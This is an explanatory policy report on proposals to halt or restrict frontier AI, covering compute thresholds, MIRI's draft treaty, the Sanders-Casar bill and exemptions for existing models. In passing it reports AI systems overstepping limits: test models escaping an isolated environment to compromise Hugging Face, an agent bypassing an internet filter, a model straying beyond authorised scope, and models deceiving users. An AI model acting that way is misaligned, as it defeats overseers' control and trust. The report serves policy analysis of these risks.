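# Everyday AI under restrictions on advanced systems: what stays available, where the line is drawn, and what it is worth

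## What non-frontier AI is, and what it means to restrict the rest

Frontier AI systems are those at or near the highest general capability existing at a given date, and non-frontier AI is everything below them. Most people use a good deal of non-frontier AI on an ordinary weekday, in spam filters, route planning, translation, fraud checks on card payments, and chat assistants that help redraft letters. Several current proposals would halt or tightly control frontier systems, and most supporters of these proposals promise that everyday services would stay available.

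The five services run on different kinds of AI. A spam filter or a fraud check is usually a specialised system, commonly called narrow AI, built and trained for a fixed, limited set of tasks. It takes in a message or a payment and produces a score. Route planning typically combines conventional path-finding software with learned estimates of traffic. The chat assistant runs on a general-purpose model, which can perform many kinds of task, including some it wasn't specifically trained for, and may well be a frontier system. Either a dedicated translation system or the chat assistant can translate, and the person reading the English text usually cannot tell which one did. A law that simply permitted "translation" would therefore leave open what kind of system may do it.

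### Making and running a model

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes conventional programs, which are lists of instructions, from AI systems, which learn from data or experience without anyone spelling out the steps. Almost all the AI systems that matter today are neural networks, mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which a big model has billions or trillions.

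Training is the computation that sets the weights. For example, a network that labels photographs outputs a probability for each possible label. The training procedure computes a score from the probability given to the correct label, adjusts the weights slightly to raise that score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For models like those behind ChatGPT, the first and largest training run teaches the model to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. Further training, called post-training, then sharpens particular skills and shapes how the model behaves towards its users. Much of post-training works by rewarding good outputs.

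Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre put the leading models of early 2025 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

Inference means running the finished model to get an answer or an action from it. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but the amount varies widely. By Aguirre's figures, the original GPT-4 used about 560 trillion FLOP for each fragment of text, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ for an answer of 500 fragments. He estimates that o3, a later OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before replying, probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question of a well-known puzzle test, which is thousands of times as much. Two systems with identical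 weights can therefore differ in what they can do, depending on how long their operator lets them compute, and a rule that counts only training FLOP does not account for the difference.

Many AI systems only supply information and leave the user to act on it. An agent carries out tasks with many steps and takes actions itself, such as searching the web, editing files and running programs, with little human direction. Aguirre treats the two as ends of a spectrum. The same model can be used at either end, because developers turn a chat model into an agent largely by giving it tools and some connecting software.

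An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. The difference matters to regulators because a company can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Three distinctions that people run together

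"Narrow", "weak" and "safely behind the frontier" describe different things, though public debate tends to treat them as the same. A system is specialised or general depending on how many kinds of task it performs, and weak or strong depending on how well it performs them. Whether it is at the frontier or behind it depends on how it ranks among the general systems that exist on a particular day.

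Chess and Go programs are specialised systems that beat every human player but can do nothing else. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, engineers could devise a way to score performance and train a narrow system to outperform people. If he is right, a rule that protects specialised systems protects some extremely strong ones. He is comfortable with that because the range of things they can do is predictable. A chess program may play a move that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will only ever play chess. The abilities of general-purpose models cannot be predicted in the same way. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text and found that it had abilities they had neither intended nor predicted.

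GPT-4 is also an example of the opposite mismatch, a general model that is weak by present standards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, while GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model OpenAI released three years later, scores 146. GPT-4 can still draft letters, write code and translate Polish, but it does most of this worse than a small modern model.

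A statute that defined specialised systems by their training objective, rather than by the range of things they can do, might exempt ChatGPT. Some people call language models narrow because their training has one objective, predicting words. Aguirre considers this misleading, since predicting text well takes many different abilities.

### "Frontier" only means something with a date attached

A model's rank changes while its weights stay exactly as they were. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table of May 2026.

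| Model | Release | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 150 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | open | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | closed | 159 |

In August 2025 GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship. Eight months later the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 as a free download. Its score is about the same as GPT-5's, though the uncertainty ranges overlap too widely for a more precise comparison. Kimi K2.6 was behind the frontier when it was released, but it would have been a frontier system the previous summer. Another open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores about 15 points higher than GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took less than a quarter of the computation.

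Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in score is 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. The hardware needed to run such models is also shrinking. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

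Four months is probably towards the low end. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, a major concern for people worried about misuse. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. It also notes that results may overstate the gap if testers run open models through outside hosting companies, because poor hosting makes a model look worse than it is. If the factor of two applied to Epoch AI's index, which is far from certain, the lag would be nearer eight months. The difference between four months and eight matters little for a law that has to last several years.

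All of these figures describe a field in which the leading developers keep advancing. If a restriction stopped only the leaders, the developers behind them would catch up in roughly the length of the lag, if they kept up their pace. They might slow down, because part of that pace may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and there would be no new stronger models to learn from. Even so, on the present figures, other companies would soon match the restricted ones.

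A rule that permits AI "below the frontier" must specify whether that frontier moves or stays fixed. If it means the most advanced AI at any given time, and some developers keep advancing under licence, the permitted range will keep widening. Tying the frontier to a fixed date or level prevents this, so everyday AI can improve only up to that limit.

### The dispute, and the promise

Many calls for restriction stem from a fear of losing control of AI. A guest commentary at RUSI, the British defence and security institute, contrasts superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons, which cannot improve themselves, copy themselves or resist a shutdown. It also cites leading scientists' warnings that no way of controlling systems more intelligent than people is in sight. Misuse is the other main worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic,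 lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control and economic disruption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to be lethal, has drafted an international agreement to halt development. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which some employees of leading AI companies endorse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Amodei wants legislation to slow the frontier down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Casar replied the same evening that AI too powerful to control needs a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic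 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has resisted recent calls for greater government oversight. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says he would accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but opposes a permanent American ban as too broad.

Some critics doubt that lawmakers can define what they want to ban. Marcus calls the bill naive about the difficulty of measuring AI against human ability. The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a similar objection to an October 2025 public statement against building superintelligence. According to the blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". The existing definitions partly support this objection. The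 October 2025 statement set a very high bar, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose models had already reached parity with typical humans on a wide variety of tasks, so on a literal reading the looser definition could cover the assistant that helped with the letter to the landlord.

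Supporters of restriction mostly say that it need not take away everyday AI. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban on advanced AI research need not remove modern chatbots or shut down the self-driving car industry. It says ChatGPT would stay available but change less often. The page also favours carve-outs (written exceptions for a named use) for medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". Aguirre is more ambitious and wants developers to keep building what he calls Tool AI, powerful systems that extend what people can do and remain under their control. He expects it to bring large gains in medicine, science and education.

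So far, most of the evidence for the promise concerns past benefits. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* points out that AI's achievements to date, such as diagnosing disease and speeding up research, did not require superintelligence. Existing benefits therefore do not depend on crossing the line, but future ones might. *Can a technology really be stopped?* concedes that people would miss out on some developments from AI that is smarter than today's but still not dangerous, and adds, without evidence, that society is mostly not clamouring for them. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, the loss could be very large.

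A government enforcing a halt would have to make sure that nobody used AI chips to develop more capable systems, so it could allow more services to continue if its inspectors could better verify how the chips were used. Verification is difficult because training and inference are so closely related. Aguirre describes training as, in effect, a long succession of inferences with small changes to the weights in between, and much the same hardware can do both. The spam filter and the bank's fraud check need comparatively little computation and raise few suspicions. The chat assistant is a harder case because it is general, it may be at the frontier when the rule takes effect, and it may run in the same data centres where its developer could train a successor.

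## Deciding which activities to stop

A government that wants to halt frontier AI can choose among five activities to stop: training new models, modifying existing ones, releasing them, running them, and doing the research that leads to better ones. This choice affects which tools ordinary people keep, even before anyone sets a limit on size or capability. For example, a chat assistant that redrafts letters would stay available for years if only training were banned, but would stop the same day if running models were banned.

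Public promises are often unclear about which of the five activities would stop. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's Senate office quotes what three AI companies once pledged to do if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Meta would "stop development" and OpenAI would "halt further development", while Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It is hard to tell whether "development" includes fixing bugs in a model already on sale, and a company that only delays deployment can keep training models in private.

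### What users would notice, and when

If a law stopped only the training of new models, users would notice no change in their chat assistant after a week, because its developer finished the model months ago. After a year, they would miss the usual upgrades. After five years, their assistant would be as old as the original GPT-4 will be in March 2028, though nobody else would have a better one. Spam filters and fraud checks would get worse much sooner, because spammers and card fraudsters keep changing their methods and operators have to keep retraining the systems in response. A ban on all training, whatever its size, would therefore weaken these small specialised systems within months and leave the most powerful chatbot unchanged, which is close to the opposite of what supporters of restriction want. The main proposals avoid this by covering only large training runs.

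Modifying a model means changing its weights after the first training run, whether through a small correction or months of post-training. Users would hardly notice a ban on modification in the first week. Within a year, they would run into faults that the developer knew about but could not fix inside the model, and businesses could no longer adapt a model to their own work by training it further. After five years, even the best-maintained model would be badly out of date. Lawmakers still have a reason to include modification in a ban, because post-training can add so much skill that a developer free to modify an old model without limit could turn it into something close to a new one.

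A ban on releases takes nothing away from existing customers at first, and its later effects are hard to see because people rarely miss a product they never had. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The release had been planned for October. Just afterwards OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, so its customers still got something new. A general legal ban would leave them without a substitute. After a year, their assistants would be no better while the developers' private models had improved, and after five years the gap between what companies had and what the public could buy might be very large.

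A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, already contains a milder rule of this kind. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar anyone from deploying a very large model without complying, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Rules on release do not cover what developers do with models internally, however, so a ban on release would not have prevented an incident that OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026. Models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

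A ban on running advanced models is the only one that would affect everyone within a week. People would immediately lose their hosted assistants, and most would probably switch to a permitted model or run an open-weight copy on their own computer. Regulators would struggle to prevent the use of such copies. After a year, businesses would be rebuilding their work around whatever remained, and after five years they would have finished. But the ban would be easy to reverse, because switching off a service leaves the model's weights intact. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came back after an 18-day suspension in 2026.

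A ban on running models can also be partial. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause on other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). An agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Most press reports called this a pause in training, but OpenAI's wording also covered inference. A similar law would let people ask a model for a travel plan but stop the model from booking the tickets.

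Stopping research takes the longest to affect users. Products would look the same after a week and nearly the same after a year, because developers would still be applying ideas they already had. By the fifth year, assistants would still make the mistakes nobody had learned to fix. The price of an answer would also have fallen less than people had hoped, because cheaper answers come largely from better methods and chips.

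### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed attempt to combine these choices is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's articles with commentary, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses all fifteen. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council and could later admit other countries to the council. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, and each council member could veto the body's decisions. The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades, with a review conference every three years. A country could leave on twelve months' notice.

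The draft restricts training and research. Existing models would keep running, and nobody would need permission to ask a chatbot a question. Inspectors would check that large clusters of chips were running existing models rather than training new ones.

The draft sorts training runs by how much computation they use. Small runs need no approval, and the largest are illegal. Any training on a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, which has a legal limit of 10²³ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ for a new model. OpenAI could therefore keep selling GPT-5 but could not do another very large round of training on it.

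Medium-sized training runs are legal, but getting them approved takes a lot of work. The developer must first give the technical body the training code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques from an official whitelist, and the technical body can halt the run later if the model shows worrying abilities. A bank retraining its fraud-detection model would probably stay far below the size where these rules start to apply. A start-up building a new language model might reach that size, and would then have to open its code and data to foreign inspectors.

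Article IV lets the technical body authorise carve-outs from these rules for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit a supervised training run above the legal limit, or give medium-sized runs a presumption of approval. A maker of self-driving cars would therefore have a fair chance of training the next version of its software, but no right to do so, because the technical body decides and either the United States or China can veto the decision. On paper, China could block a medical model meant for American hospitals, and the United States could block a Chinese carmaker's model. Writing the protected uses into the treaty itself would give hospitals and carmakers more certainty, but the list would be harder to correct if somebody used it as cover for training a general-purpose model.

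Article VIII covers research. It permits work on narrow applications, and MIRI's examples are medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. It restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, ways of manufacturing them, and training spread across many scattered computers. It also restricts methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Some of this restricted work would be illegal, and some could continue under the technical body's review. One precedent MIRI cites is the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it.

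Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They include it because the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that pace, a training run within the legal limit could achieve what took roughly 240 times as much computation at the start. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, by itself cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

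The transformer is also a good example of how hard it would be to separate research on applications from research on general models. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced it, tested it mainly on machine translation, an everyday application. An official who saw only the research plans might well have approved them under Article VIII.

The drafters expect the research rules to affect few people directly, since perhaps thousands or tens of thousands worldwide have the skills to do the restricted work. They hope the damage outside AI will be negligible, but chips may be an exception. The draft's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors, so unless a later annex narrows it, gamers could find after five years that graphics cards had stopped getting faster. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs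 on industry and financial markets.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would work through a new federal department, with international agreements to follow. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It had no number that day, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it as still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

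Besides the permanent ban on superintelligence, the bill contains a temporary pause and a lasting system of approvals. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and cover work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

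The pause has no fixed end, so it is hard to predict what users would have after a year. A cabinet department needs money from Congress and a Senate-confirmed secretary. If a hostile Congress or president withheld either, the pause would continue, and opponents of regulation would be prolonging the strictest part of the law. A fixed deadline would prevent that, but companies that disliked the coming rules could then try to delay them until the deadline passed.

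Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Tom's Guide, this penalty would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated people who broke the law recklessly. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar includes no provision for the customers of a dissolved company. If a court dissolved a developer for training one illegal model, its legal chatbot would also shut down unless a new operator took it over.

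For chatbots already on sale, the bill offers less protection than MIRI's draft. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide concludes that it would not "automatically" prohibit every existing chatbot. By an estimate MIRI cites, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, so many current chatbots run on models the bill would count as advanced. These chatbots could apparently stay on sale during the pause, which applies to development, but their makers would need a charter to keep selling them once the charter system began.

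The bill would also ban systems that display what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The examples in Roll Call are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The department could order companies to take a dangerous system off the internet, modify it or disable it. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, so on a literal reading the ban would cover some products now on sale. Its reach would depend largely on how much deception officials were willing to tolerate in an otherwise harmless assistant.

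The sponsors' one-page summary contains nothing like Article VIII's restrictions on better chips. In research, they are mainly concerned with AI that builds AI. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he describes the target more loosely, as the capacity for AI, instead of humans, to develop new AI. The difference would matter to anyone who uses a coding assistant, because a model that writes part of a training program for a human engineer contributes to new AI, but with human input.

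An American user would probably see no change in the first week. After a year, the familiar chatbots would still be available but would have no successors, and foreign developers might have better ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. After five years, the range of products would depend mainly on how quickly the department granted approvals.

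### Exempting models that already exist

An existing-model exemption lets models trained before a restriction stay in use. Without one, a government could hardly promise people that they could keep using their chat assistants during a halt. But the exemption is safe only if none of the existing models is too dangerous to run.

In August 2025 MIRI wrote that existing models did not obviously need controls on inference. Three months later Scher and colleagues wrote that inference can go uncontrolled only if a halt comes before anyone trains a dangerous system. If running a model can already cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, they wrote, governments must control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains.

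On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Lawmakers can no longer assume that every existing model is safe, as they more or less could when MIRI made its remark. The rating is one developer's judgement of its own model in one field, under its own definitions, and it does not prove that Astra could cause a catastrophe in MIRI's sense.

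The MIRI draft treats a model as existing if its developer created it before the agreement entered into force. If the agreement took effect tomorrow, Astra would be exempt, and OpenAI could run it for as long as the agreement lasted. More models could become exempt while politicians negotiate. Sanders announced his bill on the same day that OpenAI released Astra (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and more powerful models could be ready before any such bill becomes law. Developers who expect existing models to be exempt also have a good reason to finish their largest training runs before the rules take effect.

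A cut-off date in the past deals with both problems. Suppose a law exempted only models that were on the market by the end of April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro and the free Kimi K2.6 would stay available, but Astra would need separate approval to stay. No developer could gain by rushing to release a model, because the date would already have passed when the proposal became public. Legislatures sometimes backdate tax changes to the day of the announcement for the same reason.

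Astra's customers would notice within a week, and companies that had built products on it could fairly complain that the law took away something that was legal when they bought it. Most people would go back to the assistant they used in the spring. Arms control has precedents for giving up things that already exist. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. They use it to defend a training limit below the size of some current models, but the precedent supports a cut-off date equally well.

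Backdating works only while the model stays on machines that its developer controls. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If developers keep up their pace, a free model with skills similar to Astra's could appear around March or April 2027. After that, a law could still remove Astra from the market, but people could keep similar abilities on their own hardware. A government that wants to use a past cut-off date therefore has to act fairly soon.

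OpenAI took a middle course with Astra, selling the model but restricting its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This doesn't affect someone who wants a letter redrafted, but a security engineer who wants to probe her own company's network may lose her main reason for buying the model. A law could do something similar by exempting older models outright and allowing newer ones only without certain functions. However, the restricted abilities are still in the model's weights, and Scher and colleagues observe that users can get past the restrictions on frontier models fairly easily by carefully wording their requests. Limits on functions may be a reasonable stopgap while officials decide what to do with a dangerous model, but they are a poor basis for a permanent exemption.

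### How a frozen model ages

A model's training data only covers events up to a certain date. If an assistant's training stopped in October 2026, it would have no information about later elections, tax rules or drug warnings unless someone supplied it. This would cause little trouble in the first week. After a year, users would have to watch for confident but outdated answers, and after five years the assistant would need current information from other sources to answer many questions about law, prices or software.

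Much of that help does not require changing the model's weights. An operator can connect the model to a search engine, or give it current documents along with the user's question. The MIRI draft allows this because its restrictions on methods do not cover techniques, such as prompting, that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. The operator could also rewrite the model's standing instructions and fix the app around it. Small amounts of post-training would need no approval either, so a developer could still correct a particular fault. Training the model on several years of new text might be large enough to need the inspectors' consent, and would be illegal if it exceeded the post-training limit.

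Security faults are harder to fix. Once someone publishes a prompt that gets past a frozen model's restrictions, it keeps working until the operator blocks it. The operator can train a small separate filter to check requests and answers, but can't install it on copies of an open-weight model that other people run. Time does help the defenders, because researchers could study the same model for five years instead of starting again every few months, and a hospital would know how its assistant tends to go wrong.

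If people can change everything except the weights, a frozen model may still be able to do more in its fifth year than in its first, because they will find better prompts, connect more tools and let it work longer on each problem. Officials who exempt a model as harmless would therefore have to retest it from time to time.

A drafter also has to decide when a series of small updates amounts to a new model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency and testing, counts the original training run and any later "substantial modification" towards the size at which its duties apply, according to her House office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The one-page summary of the Sanders and Casar bill has no rule on routine updates, so it is unclear whether a developer could update an existing chatbot during the pause.

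The MIRI draft would also let developers train new models below the legal limit, with approval if their size required it. Five years into a halt, a user might therefore choose between a large 2026 model with old knowledge and a smaller one with current knowledge. An exemption would not require any company to keep selling the older one.

### The proposals by activity

| Activity | MIRI draft agreement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Narrower measures and precedents |
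|---|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Illegal above a set size; medium-sized runs need American and Chinese approval; carve-outs possible | Paused above a set size until the new department has staff and rules; afterwards companies need a charter and must submit plans | OpenAI's September 2026 pause included training |
| Modifying existing models | Lower limit than for new models; small updates and prompting are free | Department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities; no rule on routine updates in the one-page summary | FRONTIER Act counts substantial modifications towards its size threshold |
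| Releasing models | No separate approval in MIRI's summary | Federal approval before public deployment | S. 2938 makes deployment conditional on a federal testing programme; OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Running models | Existing models continue | No automatic ban on existing chatbots; department can order dangerous systems offline | OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models and restricted Astra's cyber functions |
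| Research | Narrow applications permitted; better chips and stronger or cheaper general training methods restricted | Aimed at AI that develops new AI | "Born secret" doctrine for nuclear research, 1946 |

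## Setting a limit on training compute and revising it

A rule that stops only large training runs needs a way to measure their size, and nearly every proposal uses FLOP. For most drafters this is a second choice. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, and testing the system afterwards is too late if it might itself be dangerous. A developer can, however, calculate the FLOP from its own plans, and an inspector can check the calculation before training starts.

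The European Commission had to define which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, and it decided that a precise list of abilities was not feasible. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission still chose it because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily.

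### Calculating the size of a run

For most language models, the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and the training procedure uses about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

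A model small enough for a phone might have 1 billion parameters and train on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A laptop-sized model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The last model is 70 times the size of the first, but training it takes about a thousand times as much computation because it also trains on 15 times as much text.

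The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter to process every token, which is no longer true of many large models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. With 37 billion as N, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report. With 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would put the model over the EU's main limit. A law that includes the formula must therefore specify which parameters to count.

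Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission gives the example of a 1-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At half the chip's top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the training used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector with both estimates can compare them. If the chips ran for much longer than the declared model needed, the developer may have trained something else as well.

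Drafters also have to say which operations count, and their choices differ. When a developer generates private training data with an AI model, the Commission counts the computation behind all of it, including the data the developer throws away. It does not count safety tests or failed experiments. It also accepts an error of 30% either way, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. Chips can run faster with less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The MIRI draft counts the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

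Drafters also have to decide whether to add successive runs together. The EU limit applies to the cumulative computation behind a model. Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft set their limits for each run and have no rule for adding runs up. A developer could therefore train the same model in a hundred successive runs, each just below the level at which inspectors get involved, and approach the prohibited total without seeking approval. Stating that all training on the same weights counts as one run would close this gap.

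### The limits in law and in proposals

Under the draft treaty, reporting and inspection begin at 10²² FLOP. A training run of that size would take about a week on sixteen H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach that threshold by accident. The treaty prohibits new training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, he proposes prohibiting training above 10²⁷ FLOP and requiring registration above 10²⁵. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four give a number. Those four would prohibit training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. The 10²⁵ limit comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a global pause. The range is wide because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows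 how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

The limits already in law do not prohibit anything. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page still has this figure in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The EU amended the Act that month but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

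The usual threshold in the United States is 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above it. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead set the line at a training cost of $100 million, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, but the governor vetoed it. The law California later passed, SB 53, uses 10²⁶, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

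| FLOP | Rule or proposal | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft agreement | The developer must report the run and get American and Chinese approval |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft agreement | Post-training of existing models is illegal |
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose; its developer has documentation and copyright duties |
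| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft agreement | Training a new model is illegal, unless a carve-out applies |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer must test the model, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| 10²⁵ | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Work on the system pauses until the new department is ready |
| 10²⁵ | Aguirre | The developer must register the run |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers, above all the largest, must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
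| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | Training is illegal |

### What developers could still train

Most well-known models exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that much computation and gpt-oss-120b about five times. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Companies rarely publish figures for their current flagships, but Aguirre's estimates for the leading models of early 2025 range from ten to a hundred times the limit. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

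Today's popular chat assistants would therefore stay available under the MIRI draft only because it exempts existing models. No developer could legally retrain one from scratch. A new model at the limit could have 70 billion parameters and train on 2.4 trillion tokens, or have 11 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens.

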